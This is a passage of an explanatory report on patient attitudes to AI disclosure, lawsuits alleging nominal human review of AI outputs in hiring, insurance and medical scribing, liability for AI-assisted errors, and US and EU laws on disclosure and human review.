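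Patients can't detect most of these uses. Ashoo cites federal data showing that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their health records in 2024, for example to flag patients at risk of readmission. Patients would not normally see these flags. Clinicians also have less reason to mention a tool once they regard it as a normal part of the job. EMARKETER's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI* reports that health systems are less likely to tell patients about AI in routine imaging, where radiologists have used it for years, than about AI that explains test results.

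### What patients want to know and will accept

In Pew Research Center's survey, 72% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. Pew also asked which uses patients should be told about and, in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), which uses they would accept.

| Task | Patients should be told | Open to AI alone | Open to AI if a human does a final review | Not open to AI |
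|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 29% | 44% | 18% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 17% | 53% | 21% |
| Taking notes in an appointment | 72% | 13% | 56% | 23% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 8% | 53% | 31% |
| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 3% | 47% | 41% |

For every task, more people were open to AI with human review than to AI alone. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* describes the 41% in the last row as people who did not want AI making a diagnosis on its own, but they had rejected AI diagnosis even with human review.

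Gallup's results look more favourable to AI than Pew's. Of the 5,330 adults Gallup surveyed, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them, and only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. Pew found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Wording probably explains much of the difference, because Gallup's question specified that a doctor could override the AI. When Pew mentioned a final human review, half of respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis with or without one, which is close to Gallup's 56%.

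This approval depends on effective review. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, physicians could change any draft but missed most of the planted errors. People who tell a pollster they are comfortable with an override may be imagining a much more reliable check.

Patients also seemed indifferent to whether the doctor or the AI reviews their medical images first. Thompson reports that 53% were comfortable with AI reviewing the images if a doctor could override it, and 52% with a doctor reviewing them with some help from AI. The order could still affect the result, because a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it.

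Gallup also found that only 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. Thompson presents this as a 20-point gap between doctors and patients, but the 56% is a share of patients, while the 36% is a share of doctors. If 45% of a doctor's patients were comfortable, that doctor would have been right to say that most were not.

It is also unclear whether acceptance is growing. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) concludes from the Gallup survey that patients are becoming more comfortable. But in a poll SSRS (2026) conducted for Ohio State University's medical centre, the share of adults open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026.

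### An experiment with honest and false labels

Nearly all of the 40 patients interviewed about AI-drafted portal messages insisted that a clinician review each draft, TechTarget reports. Many saw messaging as a transaction and thought AI could help busy clinicians answer sooner. Some wanted the clinician to write the message or talk to them in person if test results were worrying. Most wanted to know if AI was used, but they had no clear preference for how or when a clinic should tell them. Interviews with 40 people at one medical centre can reveal patients' reasons, but not how common they are.

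Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested whether telling patients that AI drafted a reply makes them less satisfied. In late 2023, they sent surveys to 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system, and 1,455 responded. Over three weeks, each participant received three invented exchanges: a request for a medication refill, a question about a side effect, and a message about a possible cancer on a scan.

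For each exchange, the researchers randomly varied whether a physician or GPT-3.5 had written the reply, and whether the reply was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled. Some labels were deliberately false. This design separates people's reaction to the text from their reaction to being told that AI wrote it.

Participants preferred the AI's text, which tended to be longer and more detailed. They rated their satisfaction with it 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale, and the feeling of being cared for 0.43 points higher. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. With the AI label, 78% of responses expressed satisfaction, compared with 82% with the human label and 81% with none.

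The label's effect did not differ detectably between AI and human text, so we can roughly add the two results. A clinic that replaced physician-written replies with openly labelled AI replies would gain 0.30 points from the AI text and lose 0.13 from the label, for a net gain of about 0.17. The seriousness of the topic made no detectable difference either, although Cavalier and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to find one.

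Satisfaction was about the same with a human label as with no label, possibly because people assume a human wrote the message unless told otherwise. The researchers did not ask participants about this. If people do assume this, many patients will wrongly believe a human drafted the reply when a clinic does not disclose that AI did.

In a follow-up, 893 participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI. A third put the most popular one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Cavalier and colleagues report that Duke is adopting this wording. The sentence is short and not alarming, but it doesn't mention AI, and "written by" would be misleading if the doctor had only approved a draft.

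The experiment is a limited guide to real clinics. Participants judged replies to someone else's invented problem, and they were older and more educated than the committee as a whole. Physicians had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so the ratings don't show how patients respond to wrong ones. The results therefore don't support the paper's suggestion that patients are free of automation bias, since a patient can prefer replies labeled as human and still follow bad advice from a machine.

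### Should clinics tell patients?

Cavalier and colleagues favour disclosure even though it slightly lowers satisfaction. They argue that patients have a right to relevant information about their care, including its source, and that hiding it would increase the power imbalance between patients and clinicians.

Disclosure can also help patients catch errors the doctor missed. The man with raised potassium might mention his new medication if the comment said that AI had drafted it without seeing his medication list. A label that mentioned only "automated tools" would give him no reason to. Focus group participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted clinics to distinguish AI-generated messages clearly from notes written by clinicians, but a draft that a doctor has half rewritten fits both categories.

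Some physicians think reviewing an AI draft makes the text their own. For *When AI Writes Back*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 physicians at the University of California, Irvine, who had used AI drafts for at least three months. Most had no ethical concerns as long as they controlled what was sent. One described the message as "practically sent in my name, but it's not necessarily written by me", and considered this fully ethical. Another compared an AI draft to a reply that a nurse or trainee writes and a physician signs off.

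That comparison is reasonable when the physician has checked the draft properly. It is weaker if patients expect nurses and trainees, but not AI, to help with messages. It fails if the review is only a formality. One physician in the study worried that overworked medical assistants would "just point and click".

Physicians also feared that a notice would alarm or mislead patients. A psychiatrist thought patients might take the notice to mean that no doctor had seen the message, and then doubt everything in it. Another physician expected complaints from patients who paid for a reply and then learned that AI had drafted it. Those patients would be paying for the physician's judgement, so the complaint would be fair only if the physician had not reviewed the draft carefully.

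The psychiatrist sometimes removed the disclaimer for patients with "technology paranoia", to spare them anxiety about a message a doctor had already approved. This makes the patients most likely to object to AI less likely than others to learn that it was used. The psychiatrist's other approach, avoiding AI drafts for these patients altogether, spares them the anxiety without hiding anything.

Too many notices could also make each one less useful. If clinics followed the majorities in Pew's survey, they would announce AI in scheduling and refills as well as in diagnosis. A patient who booked a visit, saw a doctor who used an AI scribe, and received comments on a blood test could get three notices within days and might skip the one that mattered. None of these studies measured whether this happens. Cavalier and colleagues also cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that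 a bare notice means little to patients, while a full technical explanation may overwhelm them.

Mello and colleagues, whom Ashoo quotes, argue that the duty to notify depends on how serious the physical risk is and how much a patient can do in response. Scheduling software would rank low on both. An AI scribe may pose little physical risk, but a patient can refuse the recording if asked beforehand. An AI comment on a worrying result carries more risk, and a patient who knows about the AI can ask what the doctor checked. Under this approach, many people would not get notices they say they want, since 56% think patients should be told about AI even in scheduling.

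Cavalier and colleagues also consider letting each patient decide what to be told, but expect this to be difficult in practice. Disclosure was among the most common subjects of state AI laws passed in 2026, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). In the AMA survey, physicians ranked disclosure requirements last of seven regulatory actions and clear liability rules first. But the AMA had asked what would increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it, not what patients should know.

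### What people say and what they do

In AARP's survey, nine in ten older adults said patients should have the right to be informed when AI is used in their care, but only 53% said they would want to know if AI had written or helped with a message from their doctor's office.

People's behaviour also fits poorly with some of their stated views. Only 42% of adults in the Ohio State poll were open to AI in their care, yet HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. It also reports that 44% used AI to help explain test results or a diagnosis, while in Pew's survey only 8% were open to AI explaining lab results on its own.

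These answers come from different surveys and don't necessarily contradict each other. Someone who asks a chatbot about a blood test knows they are using AI and can ignore the answer or take it to a doctor. The same person may object when a clinic uses AI without saying so. Pew found that 63% of adults wanted more say over AI in their healthcare, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Many people may care more about having control than about whether AI is involved.

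None of these surveys shows what patients do when a real message includes a notice that AI drafted it. A clinic could find out by adding a clear notice to a random selection of AI-drafted replies and handling the rest under its existing policy. It could then compare how often patients in the two groups asked questions, requested a reply without AI, ignored the advice or pointed out a mistake.

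## Reported cases and lawsuits over responsibility

Some patients, job applicants and therapy clients learned about an organisation's use of AI only after they thought it had harmed them, and several sued. Their cases raise the question of whether responsibility lies with the professional who approved the output, the employer or hospital that chose the tool, or the vendor that built it. Most of the rulings so far are on motions to dismiss, where a judge generally assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation of the law.

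### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and received no offers. He began to suspect that no human had read his applications when a rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. The time of the email is weak evidence for this, since software can send a decision that a person made hours earlier.

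In 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a hiring practice screens out a protected group more often than others, whether or not anyone intended it. In July 2024, the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

The 2024 ruling also addressed whether discrimination law covers a software vendor. The court found that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). An agent can itself be liable, and the employer may still be liable too.

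Workday told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much human review took place, which could differ between employers that use the same product. Employers delegated little to Workday if managers read every application, but if managers read only the top of the ranking, the software in effect rejected everyone else.

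In May 2025, the court let the age discrimination claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley only had to meet a lenient standard, which he did by alleging a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

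In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not allow applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the California district court rejected it in an earlier case, HR Dive reports. The plaintiffs still alleged that the software disadvantaged older workers when the court ruled again in June.

In that ruling, on June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the latest complaint. She allowed claims under California law from people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, because they alleged that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California (Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). She also allowed a claim that the software disadvantages disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid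 To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).

Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications and not at race, age or disability. Even if that is true, the software could still disadvantage disabled applicants. For example, it might give someone a lower score for a year out of work, even if the application didn't mention that the person had spent that year being treated for depression. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

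### Insurance denials that doctors allegedly approved in bulk

In two other lawsuits, patients accuse health insurers of letting software deny coverage while doctors or other staff formally approved the decisions. If the allegations are true, both are large-scale examples of nominal review.

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", identifies claims for treatments that do not match pre-set criteria. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, traces the lawsuit over Cigna's claim denials to an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which reported that Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors allegedly signed denials in batches, so many requests may have received less than 1.2 seconds of individual attention.

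Cigna says PxDx is a simple sorting process for common, relatively low-cost treatments and uses neither AI nor an algorithm. It also says the review happens only after treatment and that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim. A doctor may add little by checking every case against a clear rule that humans set in advance. But the patients argue that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director.

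Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used PxDx to issue the denials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California sided with the patients on this point in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plan's wording clearly ruled out leaving the decision to an algorithm while a medical director merely "pushes the button". He added that, on the facts alleged, doctors could not even oversee the algorithm in 1.2 seconds per request.

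In a different part of the ruling, the judge sided with Cigna and dismissed three plaintiffs' legal claims about the use of PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not reviewed their insurance claims and they offered no evidence to the contrary. Cigna also said that it sends patients a separate letter after a PxDx denial. Another plaintiff had received a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his insurance claim, but he said he learned about the practice only from ProPublica's article.

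Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the trial was set for November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool projects how long patients will need rehabilitation, for example in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. Patients and their families allege that the insurer used these projections in place of doctors' judgement to cut off coverage. UnitedHealth calls the tool a guide. In its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), the company says it has repeatedly told the plaintiffs that their allegation is false.

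InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* describes a report by the news site STAT that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Even if managers applied the goal to an employee's average rather than to every patient, the employee could rarely depart from the software's projection without offsetting the difference in other cases. Such a target would give employees a strong reason not to disagree with the tool, even though they would have the formal authority to do so.

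The court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed two contract claims to proceed because UnitedHealth's own plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, the evaluation and pay of staff who recommend care, and the work of its internal AI review board, but not the source code.

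That order cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its nH Predict software. The increase doesn't show how many denials were wrong, or how much of it the software caused. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020, so the insurer can't easily shift responsibility to an outside vendor. The case was still in its early stages in September 2026, when the judge extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to October (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026)). No court has decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement.

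### Suits over recorded appointments

Patients have also sued hospitals for using ambient scribes without proper consent. In November 2025, a patient filed the first of these suits to attract wide attention, against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego. He says a clinic used Abridge's scribe to record his July appointment, and that he found out when he read his visit notes (Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

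The complaint also alleges that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent, according to de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. Holland & Knight (2026) describe the same allegation in a second California case, Stewart v. Kurien, and attribute the false statements to notes that the tool generated. If this is true, doctors approved notes that were wrong about what they themselves had said to the patient, an error they could have caught without searching the chart. That would be strong evidence that they had barely read the notes, although a doctor who usually asks patients for consent might wrongly remember having asked this one.

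EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* notes that Abridge gives clinicians a script for requesting consent. Abridge can therefore argue that it provided a way to comply, and the hospital can argue that individual clinicians failed to use it. A hospital could prevent recording without consent more reliably by blocking recording until the clinician confirms that the patient has agreed.

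In April 2026, three patients brought a similar case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare. In their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), they object to both the recording of conversations and their transfer to outside systems. According to the complaint described in National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*, patients of Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania knew that their doctors would use an AI tool, but not that Abridge would receive the conversations and could keep them for its own commercial purposes. Dayton Children's Hospital faces a similar class action, as Van Alstin reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. These allegations remain unproven.

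A vendor's use of recordings can affect whether it is liable. In August 2026, a federal court in California let wiretapping claims proceed against Otter.ai, which makes a note-taker for online meetings. The court rejected Otter's argument that it was merely a tool of the person who had invited it, because Otter allegedly kept the recordings and used them to improve its own models (National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?*). By the same reasoning, a scribe company that only returned a transcript to the doctor would have a better defence than one that trained its product on the conversation.

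A Washington State judge ruled that patients have no right to the audio from an ambient scribe, likening it to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. A patient who disputes a note's account of a visit might therefore be unable to get the best evidence of what happened.

### Koko and therapists who used ChatGPT

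Koko is an online service where people write about a problem and receive short, anonymous messages of support from other users. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that the helpers had been able to use replies drafted by the language model GPT-3. The trial involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. A helper could send, edit or discard each draft.

Morris reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times fell by half. But he said the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, and Koko withdrew the feature. Critics accused the company of experimenting on vulnerable people without informed consent. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and that users had known about it.

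These statements leave it unclear who knew what, and when. Morris also gave no figures for how much the ratings fell after people learned about the AI. In Cavalier and colleagues' experiment on portal messages, an AI label lowered satisfaction only slightly. People may care more about who wrote a message when its main value is that another person took the trouble to write it, but Koko's announcement has too little detail to establish this.

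For the 2025 *MIT Technology Review* article *Therapists are secretly using ChatGPT*, Laurie Clarke interviewed clients whose therapists had secretly used chatbots. One of them, Declan, accidentally saw his therapist's screen during a video session. The therapist was typing Declan's words into ChatGPT and choosing what to say next from its answers. When Declan raised it at their next session, the therapist cried and explained that he had run out of ideas, but still charged for the session.

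Another client, Hope, wrote to her therapist after her dog died. She found the reply consoling until she noticed a line at the top offering a "more human, heartfelt version" of the message. The therapist said she had used AI because she had never had a pet herself. Hope, who had started therapy partly because she found it hard to trust people, felt betrayed.

These therapists reviewed the AI's output in some sense, since they chose what to say or send. Their clients objected mainly to the secrecy and to getting a machine's response when they expected the therapist's own. Better review would not have solved either problem. A therapist who types a client's words into an ordinary chatbot may also breach confidentiality, however good the answer is. The therapists bear most of the responsibility because nobody made them use the tool.

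### Who can be liable for a medical error

In the United States, state medical boards license and discipline doctors. Their national organization, the Federation of State Medical Boards, issued recommendations on AI in 2024. Under these recommendations, a physician who chooses to use AI is responsible for responding appropriately to its output, is accountable for any harm, and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. The recommendations guide the boards but do not bind courts.

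If the man with raised potassium had a cardiac arrest two weeks after his physician approved the draft putting off his next test for three months, he could sue the physician for malpractice. He would argue that a reasonable doctor would have checked his medication list and that doing so would have prevented the harm. He could also sue the hospital, which is usually liable for its employees' negligence. The hospital might also have been negligent itself, for example if it had bought a tool that had no access to medication lists and given doctors only seconds to check its drafts.

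His third option, a product-liability claim against the vendor for a defective design or an inadequate warning, would be harder. US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. He would usually have to show that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult when he can't see how the model works. The vendor could also argue that it had told doctors to check every draft. Courts often accept a similar argument about prescription drugs, where a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor rather than the patient.

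In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Michelle Mello and Neel Guha found so few court decisions about injuries from AI that they had to draw on cases about older software. They also warned hospitals to watch for contracts that shift liability from the vendor to the hospital. A hospital that signs one may have to pay for a defect it could not have found.

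Product-liability claims over AI may be getting easier to bring. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to proceed against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI after a teenage user's suicide. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. No professional reviewed the chatbot's output before it reached the user, so the ruling doesn't settle how liability works when a doctor approves the output. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026.

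### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Jurors may judge a doctor differently depending on what the AI found. To test this, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, 2025). The table shows roughly how many sided with the patient.

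| What participants learned about AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

Rejecting a correct AI finding made the radiologist look significantly worse. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist offered no clear protection compared with using no AI. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow up whatever the AI flags, even when she thinks it is wrong. That would catch some cancers but also lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies. Participants were generally more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes, so evidence about a tool's false alarms could reduce this pressure.

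In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 2,000 adults judged a doctor's treatment decision. Doctors could reduce their liability risk by accepting AI advice that matched standard care, but rejecting AI advice to use an unusual treatment gave them no similar protection. The size of these effects in court is uncertain because both experiments used short written scenarios, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

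### Is it fair to blame the reviewer?

There are good reasons to hold the reviewing doctor responsible. The doctor knows the patient, is trained to spot medical errors and can reject the draft. The flight simulations in *Check the box!* also suggest that people take more care when they are held accountable. If approving a draft carried no responsibility, a doctor would have less reason to read it, and the doctor, hospital and vendor could all blame one another when a patient is injured.

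The main reply is that reviewers often control neither the tool nor their workload. A doctor can't change what chart data goes into the prompt, and may have no say in how many messages arrive. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. The experiments strengthen this reply. When most physicians miss the same planted error, as they did in Biro and colleagues' study, punishing one who misses it at work is unlikely to stop the next one from missing it. The hospital and vendor are better placed to prevent it because they can change the tool or allow more time.

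That doesn't excuse every reviewer. A common error can still be careless, and professionals can sometimes refuse to sign what they haven't read. A doctor who approved denials in 1.2 seconds each would know that this wasn't a real review, whatever targets the employer had set. But the employer that designed such a process would deserve more of the blame, because it would have made proper review impossible for everyone.

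Blame should depend largely on what each party could have changed. Declan's therapist chose the chatbot, decided when to use it and could have told Declan, so the therapist bears nearly all of the responsibility. A hospital doctor who has a full inbox and is required to use a tool has far fewer choices. A vendor that knows its tool often omits urgent symptoms is still responsible even if it tells users to check the output, particularly if it sells the tool as a way to save time. Several parties can share responsibility, and an injured patient shouldn't have to work out each party's share before getting compensation.

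### How common are such failures?

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often AI-assisted decisions go wrong, and their number could greatly understate the number of errors. People can sue only if they suspect that AI was involved, and many of those described here found out by chance, from a visit note, a news article or a shared screen. A patient who received a wrong AI-drafted reply and recovered anyway would probably never know.

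It could also exaggerate one company's role. Abridge appears in most of the recording suits, but that may reflect how widely hospitals use it and how readily lawyers copy a successful complaint. The figure of 300,000 denials in the Cigna case includes any payment requests the insurer was right to reject.

Mobley's rejections are similarly hard to interpret. If an applicant had a 2% chance of an offer from each application, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. At a 5% chance per application, it would be only 0.6%. A long run of rejections could therefore result from ordinary bad luck in a difficult market or from biased software. To distinguish between them, the court would need to know how the same software scored similarly qualified applicants who were younger, white or not disabled.

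## What laws require on disclosure and human review

In some places, a clinic or employer does not have to disclose its use of AI if a person checks the output. Other places require that check. Colorado's new law on automated decisions can apply even when a person checks the output, and several states ban some uses of AI even if a professional reviews the results. Many of these laws are new, and several take effect on January 1, 2027.

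### Laws under which review removes a duty

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must say in each message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

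Under AB 3030, a Californian doctor who approves an AI draft doesn't have to mention the AI, even though most US adults say they want to know. The exemption's main benefit is that it gives clinics a reason to have someone read every draft. But it relies on reviewers catching mistakes, and the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed most of the planted errors. In California, replies with missed errors could reach patients without any notice that AI was used. The law sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't require the clinic to record what the reviewer checked.

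California's privacy rules give human involvement a similar effect but define it in more detail. From January 1, 2027, they cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT), the term California and Colorado use for software that makes or shapes decisions about people. The rules apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision, such as one about a job or healthcare. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business avoids the rules if the person involved knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

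If nobody meets that test, the business must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the software used their data, and usually offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. According to National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*, an employer might not have to offer either if it uses the tool only to assess whether an applicant can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An applicant rejected by the software could then have a right to an explanation but no right under these rules to have a person read the application.

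The rules also leave out many smaller employers. They cover only businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

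Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but under European regulators' guidelines the oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's highest court made it harder to rely on a formal human decision in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decided whether to grant the loan.

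### Laws that require a person to review

Illinois, Maine and Colorado let therapists use AI to suggest treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them. Colorado's HB 26-1195 took effect on August 12, 2026. National Law Review (2026) reports that it makes the therapist responsible for reviewing all AI output, including therapy notes and billing. Before AI records or transcribes a session, the therapist must explain its purpose and get written consent.

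Colorado also bars AI from therapeutic communication with clients unless the therapist takes part in real time. This seems to prevent a therapist from giving clients a therapy chatbot to use alone at night, as some Therabot users did. The act exempts research overseen by an ethics board, as well as wellness tools and federally authorised technologies that disclose that they don't replace clinical care.

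These therapy laws specify who must review the output but very little about how. A therapist could say she had reviewed a note whether she compared it with her memory of the session or only clicked "approve".

From July 1, 2027, California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to National Law Review (2026). If they rely primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files, evaluations or witness interviews.

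Suppose software flags a call-centre worker who answers 40 calls a day when her colleagues answer 60. Her manager couldn't dismiss her just by approving the flag. He would have to check other evidence, such as the call records, which might show that she handles the longest complaints. The worker would also get a notice naming someone she could ask about the decision. But an employer could avoid having to check other evidence by claiming that the software was only one of several factors. These provisions also don't cover hiring.

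California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another competent licensed professional to deny health insurance coverage for care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa and Nebraska have also passed laws that bar insurers from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician, according to National Law Review (2026).

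A list of what the reviewer must consider makes it easier to prove that a review was nominal. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a denial, as the patients suing Cigna allege, could hardly claim to have considered the patient's history. SB 1120 doesn't prevent software from approving care by itself. That seems reasonable, since a wrong approval costs the insurer money and doesn't leave a patient without treatment, as a wrong denial can.

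The EU's AI Act places part of the responsibility for human oversight on the companies that build the software. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them.

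High-risk systems include some medical devices and software that filters job applications. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties may never apply to tools such as the one in Groningen, which the hospital there does not regard as a medical device.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

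Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It drops the earlier duties to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and assess each system's impact every year, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). It relies more on telling people about the software and giving them a second chance after an unfavorable decision.

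The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision about employment, healthcare, insurance or several other subjects. To meet that standard, the software's output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law has no general exception for decisions a human reviews, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026).

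The law excludes some tools that only summarise, organise or draft information for a person. An AI summary of a résumé could fall outside the law, even if it left out the qualification that would have got the applicant an interview. The law would probably apply to an employer that used an AI score based on the same résumé.

The state adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes their central presumption. If an employer reviews a tool's score, ranking or recommendation about someone before or during a decision, the state presumes that this output materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so.

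In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top person on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

Employers can also cite a decision that departed from the AI's output as evidence of human review. But a manager who independently agrees with a good ranking would have less evidence to offer, and an employer could encourage pointless disagreements to create a better record.

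The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to an earlier draft of the rules. It asked the state to narrow the presumption and to allow at least 12 months after publication before the duties begin. Crenshaw (2026) also complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs.

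When a covered tool contributes to a rejection, the employer must explain its role within 30 days. The applicant can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for "meaningful human review". The act defines this more fully than the other American laws discussed here. The reviewer must:

- have the authority to change the decision and training in how to review it
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
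- not default to the system's output
- know enough about the tool's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors to understand the output

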